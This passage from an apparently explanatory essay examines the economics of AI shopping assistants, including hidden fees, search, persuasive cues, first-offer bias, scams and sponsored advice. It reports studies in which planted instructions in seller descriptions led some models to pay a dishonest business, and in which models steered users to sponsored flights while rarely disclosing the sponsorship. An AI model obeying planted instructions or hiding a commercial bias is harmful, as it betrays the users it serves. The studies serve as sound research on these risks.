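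The most important difference concerns the companies, which could earn a transparency badge by listing both fees openly and leaving cancellation unobstructed. Renters valued the badge at about $6.50, and on average 5.6 of the six companies had it. Companies would have less reason to want the badge if customers never read the terms. When Huang and Xiao replaced the renters with simple programs that did not read, AI-run companies obstructed cancellation at half of the storefronts, and assistants raised unassisted renters' spending by $5.60 a day. The margin of error on that increase includes zero, but the result is a good reason not to assume that real renters without assistants would be as safe as the simulated ones.

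### Better comparisons and higher prices

Sellers can also take back some of the gains even when nothing is hidden. *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* (Lucier, Immorlica and colleagues, 2026) models rational buyers who see every price. It distinguishes between search that takes less effort per seller and search that gives a buyer more information about each seller before she buys.

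If the sellers that buyers continue to consider are all alike, easier search provably leaves buyers at least as well off in the long run, even when sellers adjust their prices. Gamp and Krähmer were more pessimistic about easier search because some buyers in their model cannot judge quality.

More informative search can hurt buyers by weakening competition. Suppose a customer would pay up to $1,000 for a caterer who meets her needs. Two caterers with no costs set their prices in advance. Each has an 80 percent chance of being free on the day and, independently, a 50 percent chance of being able to cater for her guests' diets. Searching costs nothing.

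| What the assistant checks | Value of a caterer who passes | Chance that both pass | Customer's average gain | Caterers' average revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date only | $500 | 64% | $320 | $160 |
| Date and diets | $1,000 | 16% | $160 | $480 |

The second check prevents bad matches and raises the total gain from $480 to $640. But a caterer who passes both checks rarely has a rival who also passes, so each caterer can charge more, and the customer's gain falls by half.

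An AI buyer that makes fewer mistakes may face worse offers. In *Accuracy Is Not Welfare*, Ning (2026) had AI buyers choose between two subscriptions with complicated but fully disclosed charges. Buyers with a calculator picked the best offer 84 percent of the time, while buyers shown each contract's verified total did so 69 percent of the time. Ning then calculated which prices and descriptions would be profitable for sellers facing each kind of buyer. In the worst case for consumers, buyers shown totals gained 53.1 units and buyers with calculators gained only 32.9.

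The prices at which a buyer makes mistakes matter more to a seller than how often the buyer makes them, because a rare mistake at a high price can earn the seller more than a common one at a low price. Ning's ranking is uncertain, because the advantage of showing totals ranged from −13.3 to 33.8 when the calculation was repeated on resampled scenarios.

### Buyers who check only when it is worth the trouble

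The hotel model takes the share of naive guests as given. In practice, people may look harder at a contract when a mistake would cost them more. Balzer and Young (2026), in *The Depth and Reach of Exploitation*, build a model around this response. Let x be what a naive buyer loses by choosing the wrong contract, and F(x) the share of buyers for whom checking costs less than that. The seller also gives up some value, L(x), when it has to distort the product to exploit people. A monopolist chooses x to maximize

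(1 − F(x)) × (x − L(x)).

A larger hidden fee x earns the seller more from each naive buyer but leaves fewer naive buyers. This limits the fee the seller charges, which protects even the buyers who never check.

An assistant can remove the restraint if it reaches the wrong people. Suppose L is zero and a monopolist has 100 customers. Sixty would check the contract if a mistake cost them more than $10, and the other forty only if it cost more than $24. The seller takes $10 from everyone, because that earns $1,000, while taking $24 from the forty would earn $960.

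| Who gets a free assistant | Loss the seller imposes | Customers who remain naive | Total cost to customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $10 | 100 | $1,000 |
| Twenty who check readily | $24 | 40 | $1,360 |
| Twenty who seldom check | $10 | 80 | $800 |

In the second row, taking $10 from each of the remaining eighty would earn the seller only $800, so the seller targets the forty who seldom check. The other forty each put in $10 worth of effort to protect themselves. If the first people to use AI assistants are the ones who were already careful with contracts, the early effect on everyone else could resemble this row.

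Assistants that rescue people after they have signed can make them less careful beforehand. If an assistant catches half of all mistakes, a customer who used to check once she could lose $10 now checks only once she could lose $20, because she expects to lose only half of it. The seller can then double the loss it imposes, and customers are no better off on average. In one of Balzer and Young's examples, customers become steadily worse off as the chance of rescue rises, until that chance passes about 53 percent.

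Balzer and Young assume that buyers know roughly how much checking would save them before they check. That is a lot to expect of someone who has never thought about the fee. Their buyers also misjudge their own behavior, like a borrower who chooses a flexible loan because she expects to repay it early and then makes only the minimum payments. An AI assistant that reads the loan agreement perfectly will not help her unless it can also predict how she will repay.

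Competition can leave buyers worse off in this model. A monopolist limits how much it exploits its customers because greater losses would prompt more of them to check. A competing seller that did the same would lose naive buyers to its rivals, because a less exploitative contract looks less attractive to them. Competition still passes the sellers' profits back to buyers, but Balzer and Young prove that in some markets buyers lose more from the deeper exploitation and the extra effort of avoiding it than they gain. They expect this to be more likely for temptations such as gambling than for goods that people buy too little of, such as exercise.

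Whenever competition harms buyers in this way, the share who are naive falls or stays the same. More people may check their contracts after new sellers arrive because leaving them unread has become more dangerous. An observer could wrongly conclude that the market was educating its customers.

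## How sellers can exploit AI buyers, and whom the assistant serves

An AI buyer can choose badly even after reading every clause of a contract. Sellers write most of what it reads, and the wording of a product description or the speed of a reply can sway a language model.

### What one sentence is worth

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured this influence in money. They showed a model two products with the same price, rating and specifications, added a sentence to one description, and asked which product it would recommend. Then they raised that product's price in steps. The added sentence is worth the smallest percentage price increase at which the share of trials where the model still picks that product falls to one half.

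At equal prices, OpenAI's GPT-4o picked the headphones with a strong claim about their popularity in all 144 trials. It preferred them until they cost about 13 percent more, or $17 on a $130 pair. For each of six kinds of sentence, the model chose the headphones with that sentence in at least 95 percent of equal-price trials, but the extra price it would accept ranged from 1.6 to 21.4 percent. Counting its choices at equal prices would not have shown this difference.

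The main test covered 113,472 trials on seven models. The table shows three of those models and Jev, which was tested separately and gives probabilities instead of text.

| Sentence added to the headphones | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Llama-3.3-70B | Jev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong claim of popularity | 12.9% | 1.8% | 13.4% | 2.0% |
| Very strong claim of popularity | 21.4% | 8.0% | 15.1% | 15.4% |
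| Endorsement by relevant experts | 19.8% | 1.6% | 14.0% | 1.5% |
| Few left in stock | 1.6% | 0% | 0% | 0.3% |
| Return rate, worded positively | 22.3% | 7.6% | 0% | 0% |

Some of this influence is reasonable, because the model had no grounds to doubt the claims and a product that many people buy may well be better. The result in the last row is harder to defend. GPT-4o would pay 22 percent more when the description gave the share of buyers who keep the product than when it gave the share who return it, even though the return rate was the same.

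The models showed some discernment. GPT-4o gave almost no weight to an endorsement by experts in the wrong field. The percentages also depend on how strongly a model reacts to price. Claude Sonnet usually chose the endorsed headphones at equal prices but switched when they cost slightly more. Rewording the question changed the strongest effects by up to 8 points. Most of these models were also much less capable than the best ones available in 2026.

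### Taking the first offer

In the simulated market of *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), AI assistants ordered meals or hired contractors by exchanging messages with AI-run businesses. Every model favored the first offer it received, choosing it 60 to 100 percent of the time. The models seldom chose the third offer. In some conditions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the first offer every time.

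Suppose three plumbers offer to do the same job for $200, $180 and $160, and their offers arrive in that order. An assistant that accepts the first offer pays $40 too much, although nobody has hidden anything. The cheapest plumber would gain more from replying faster than from cutting his price, which weakens the price competition that usually protects buyers.

More choice made the results worse. When the assistants saw a hundred search results instead of three, buyers' total gains fell by 4 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 and 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. (GPT-5 was running with minimal reasoning, so it may do better in normal use.)

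More capable models are better at comparing offers that arrive together. *PriceBench* (2026) tested 28 models on hotel bookings and found that the more capable ones chose more consistently based on price and quality. Five models always picked the first hotel listed, so a website that sets the order would control 88 to 100 percent of their bookings. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) also found that smaller models strongly preferred the first option.

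Inspecting every offer also takes time and computing power. *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices when product details were costly* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes Davood Wadi and Yu Ma's test of eight models. The models were less likely to find the lowest unit price when their instructions were vague and looking at product details carried a cost. An assistant in that position resembles Spiegler's bank customers, who checked one fee and ignored the rest.

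### Fake credentials, fake deals and fake shops

*Magentic Marketplace* also included dishonest businesses. Some invented awards or reviews, some spread alarming stories about competitors, and others put fake instructions to the assistant in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of the tactics, though Gemini was vulnerable to the strongest fake instructions. GPT-4o and two small open models did much worse, and fake instructions often led them to send all their payments to the dishonest business.

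A year later, models still differed widely. *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) tested nine models on 6,156 Christmas shopping trips. They bought an obviously fake deal 37 percent of the time, and only Claude Opus never did. If each model made the same number of trips, the other eight bought it about 42 percent of the time on average. A user's protection therefore depends heavily on which model the assistant runs on, which many users won't know.

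The whole shop can be fake too. CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* (2026) reported before Black Friday that AI bots were steering people to shops that scammers had built with AI. Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, reports a test in which the company Podqi asked chatbots where to buy about 151 brands. Risky sites appeared in 15 percent of Perplexity's answers, 8 percent of ChatGPT's and 4 percent of Gemini's. Of the answers that showed such a site, 57 percent recommended it and 9 percent warned against it. Smaller brands suffered most, so the fake shops also took business from honest firms that were already hard to find.

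Honest sellers may feel pressure to write for AI buyers as aggressively as their rivals do. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) tested skincare product recommendations from three models. Authoritative marketing language, including invented clinical evidence, helped a brand as much as an extra 0.17 stars in its rating. The payoff on their measure was 0.802 when one brand used such language, but only 0.007 for each brand when all of them did. Brands that abstained while others used it got no recommendations.

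In the experiment, firms that held back lost everything, while firms that took part ended up about where they started. This is close to Akerlof and Shiller's claim that decent firms have to join in. But the researchers chose each brand's strategy, so the experiment shows the incentives, not how real companies would respond to them. Companies can also optimize using only true statements, and so take part without deceiving anyone.

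### Many buyers with the same weakness

People differ, so a misleading offer usually fools only some of them. Copies of one model behave much more alike, as GPT-4o's 144 identical choices suggest.

In the hotel example, hiding the fee is profitable only when more than 50 percent of guests are naive, so hotels reveal it when four guests in ten are. Suppose the other six all rely on the same assistant to warn them about fees, and a hotel finds a wording that the assistant misses. The naive share rises from 40 to 100 percent, and hiding the fee becomes profitable again. If those six guests had used six different assistants and only one had missed the wording, the share would have risen to 50 percent, and hiding the fee would still not have been profitable.

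Sellers can search for such a wording in private by running the model as often as they like before any customer sees the offer. Buecheler and colleagues showed how easily this works with harmless sentences. They tried nine sentences on five pairs of headphones, picked the one with the largest effect, and tested it again. In the second test, its effect was 13.3 percentage points larger than the average of the nine.

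A developer that corrects a weakness in a model protects every user at once, whereas a campaign about hotel fees has to persuade guests one at a time. The damage from a shared weakness therefore depends on how soon the developer notices it, and a seller that has found one will not report it.

### What an assistant reveals about its user

Information also leaks from the buyer to the seller. Alavi and Nozari (2026), in *When Agents Shop for You*, had an AI buyer discuss wireless headphones with an AI seller in 720 conversations. In half of them, the buyer received only a description of its user, such as a consultant who travels often or a student on a tight budget. In the other half, it received a dollar budget and strict orders to keep the amount secret. Another model then read each conversation and estimated the most the user would pay, which ranged from $50 to $500.

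| What the buyer was told | Rise in the estimate per extra $100 the user would pay | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the user | $100 | $48 |
| Secret budget | $21 | $92 |

The description revealed far more than the secret number did. Deleting every mention of the user's job, lifestyle and possessions from the conversations hardly helped, since the estimate still rose by $93 per $100. The way the assistant shopped gave the user away, for example whether it asked about sound quality or hesitated over a $40 difference. Telling the assistant to keep quiet about money cannot prevent this, because it is doing what its user wanted. Alavi and Nozari suggest sending requests through an anonymous intermediary or pooling them with other people's, though the service would be less personal.

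They wrote each description to suggest a particular spending level, so real requests may reveal less. The sellers also didn't use the estimates to set prices. A seller who knows a customer would pay $300 for headphones still can't charge her that much if her assistant sees a rival's offer of the same pair for $110.

Sellers might find it more useful to know whether a customer will avoid their fees. In the hotel example where eight in ten guests were naive, those guests paid $104, while guests with assistants bore only $85. If hotels could recognize the assistants and quote them a separate price, competition would bring both groups to $100. The assisted guests would lose their subsidy, and the naive guests would pay $4 less but still be just as mistaken about the fee.

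### Who pays the assistant

An assistant that sellers cannot fool may still work partly for them. Google began showing adverts in its AI Overviews on desktop computers in May 2025, according to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), and had extended them to eleven more countries by December. OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in January 2026, and within six weeks they were reportedly bringing in revenue at a rate of about $100 million a year.

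A commission on sales is more likely to affect an assistant's advice than a labelled advert shown next to it. Roman Inderst and Marco Ottaviani analysed this problem in 2012 for human advisers, such as brokers who recommend financial products and take payments from the firms that supply them. In their analysis, the effect of a commission depends largely on whether customers suspect a bias. Wary customers allow for it, and the commission may even be useful to them, because it can pay the adviser to find out which product suits them. Customers who believe the advice is neutral end up paying high prices that fund high commissions.

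An example shows why competition between suppliers doesn't help those trusting customers. Two firms sell equally good products that cost $50 to supply, and the customer will pay up to $100 for whichever one her adviser recommends. Because she doesn't compare offers, a firm can't win her business by cutting its price, but it can by raising the adviser's commission. If the adviser cares only about the commission, the firms bid it up to $50 and make no profit, while she pays $100.

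In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models would act like this adviser. They told 23 models that the company running the assistant earned a commission from certain airlines, and suggested, but did not require, that the models favor those airlines. The user then asked for a flight, and the model could recommend a cheap one or a sponsored one at nearly twice the price. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time.

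The rate was 83 percent for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50 percent for GPT-5.1, 37 percent for Gemini 3 Pro and 28 percent for Claude 4.5 Opus. On average, models recommended the expensive flight to 64 percent of users who seemed well off and 49 percent of those who seemed poor. The models rarely gave false information about the flights, but they often failed to mention the sponsorship. GPT-5.1 left it out 89 percent of the time and Claude 4.5 Opus 98 percent. If users think such a recommendation is neutral and the company knows this, the company is deceiving them even if everything the model tells them is true.

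People respond to sponsored advice. *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) cites an analysis of 121 randomized trials that found AI models were as persuasive as humans. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes two experiments by Salvi and colleagues in which 2,012 participants chose e-books. A chatbot that actively promoted randomly chosen sponsored books got far more people to pick them than ordinary search placement did. But when participants could swap their book for $1, the groups did not differ significantly, so the experiments don't show that persuaded readers valued their books less.

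A website that earns commissions may not choose the AI design that is best for shoppers. In the model of *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026), AI can raise the website's profit and shoppers' gains at the same time, but the design the website prefers does not guarantee either increase.

### Whether loyalty would win customers

Suppose an assistant costs $5 a month per user to run. One company gives its assistant away and earns $8 a month in commissions from each user by steering her towards purchases that cost her an extra $12 a month. A loyal competitor takes no commissions and charges $5. A naive user sees a choice between paying nothing and paying $5. If the loyal company explains the commissions and she believes it, she will switch and save $7 a month, as Shapiro would predict.

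An informed user will not switch to the loyal assistant if she can keep the free one and avoid its steering. *Just Ask for a Table* repeated Wu and colleagues' experiments on twelve models and tested what users could say to avoid sponsored recommendations. A short request for a table of the options worked best. It cut the rate of sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average for ten open models, and to zero for two from OpenAI, but it did not work for harmful products. If an informed user would pay $1 a month to avoid the trouble of making that request, she is better off with the free assistant than with the loyal one at $5. The loyal company has then paid to educate a customer who stays with its rival, which is another case of the curse of debiasing.

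The free company makes $3 a month on each naive user. Competition cannot easily lead companies to return that money through a lower price, because the price is already zero. Companies may instead spend the money on a better assistant, so naive users could get something back for their $12, or companies could keep it, as the British banks with free accounts did.

A company whose assistant is loyal to users also has to convince them of it. A user sees the flight she took, but not the cheaper ones her assistant left out, so loyalty is close to a credence good. Track records are the obvious remedy, and they do help assistants judge the firms that supply them. *The User Asks, Platforms Compete* (Hong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) simulated shopping platforms that competed for an assistant's recommendation. A third of the platforms described their products in confident, one-sided terms without inventing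 facts, and they took 73 to 78 percent of the top places. When the assistant kept a record of how each platform's claims had compared with the user's experience, their share fell to between 36 and 41 percent. Users also bought the product known to suit them about 6 percentage points more often.

Records take time to build, and more competitors make it take longer. Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation*, let r be the true value of what a platform recommends, between 0 and 1, and let the platform claim

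A = r + λ(1 − r).

An honest platform sets λ at 0, and one that calls everything perfect sets it at 1. If the assistant believes the platforms' claims, there is an equilibrium in which every platform sets λ at 1, because a platform that claimed less would lose business. All the claims are then identical, and the assistant picks at random. It can do better by subtracting each platform's past exaggeration from its new claims, but it learns about a platform only when the user buys there.

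Zheng and colleagues prove how much a user can lose while learning which platform is best. Suppose her regular platform is worth 0.5 to her. Nine others become available, one worth 1 and the rest worth nothing, and all ten claim to be perfect. Over her first five purchases she averages at most 0.3, less than if she had stayed with her regular platform. With a hundred platforms, she averages at most 0.03 over her first fifty. She eventually comes out ahead, but the number of purchases this takes grows in proportion to the number of platforms.

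A user choosing among assistants would face the same problem with worse information. The model assumes that she learns the exact value of everything she buys, and most people use one or two assistants, not ten.

Outside testers are in a better position because they can put the same request to an assistant hundreds of times and change only which flight is sponsored. That test would be hard to run on a human broker. The gap between 83 and 28 percent in Wu and colleagues' results is large enough to guide a choice. But the researchers wrote the instructions for the models they tested. A company writes its own instructions, usually in private, and can change them the day after a test.

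### Retailers that keep agents out

Some retailers refuse to deal with outside assistants. In early 2026, eBay changed its user agreement to forbid agents from placing orders without its permission. Amazon sued over Perplexity's shopping tool, arguing that the tool was disguised as an ordinary browser and put customers' accounts at risk. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to keep showing people adverts and sponsored results.

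The security argument has real support. If an agent that can log in and pay obeys instructions planted in a product listing, it could order things its user never wanted, and the retailer would have to deal with the complaints and refunds. Several of the models in *Magentic Marketplace* were easy to mislead in this way.

Retailers also have money at stake. StubHub earned more when it showed fees late, and memory sellers on Pricewatch relied on selling upgrades. An assistant that compares final prices threatens both kinds of income, and it may never look at the adverts a retailer sells.

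A retailer's rules for AI agents give some indication of whether it is more concerned with security or with its margins. If security is the main worry, it should admit agents that identify themselves and meet a published standard. Blocking even those agents, while offering its own assistant that never mentions a cheaper shop, would suggest that it is protecting its margins. An agent's disguise is also ambiguous, because it may be meant to evade a security check or to get the same price as other buyers from a seller that would otherwise recognize an AI assistant and could charge it more.
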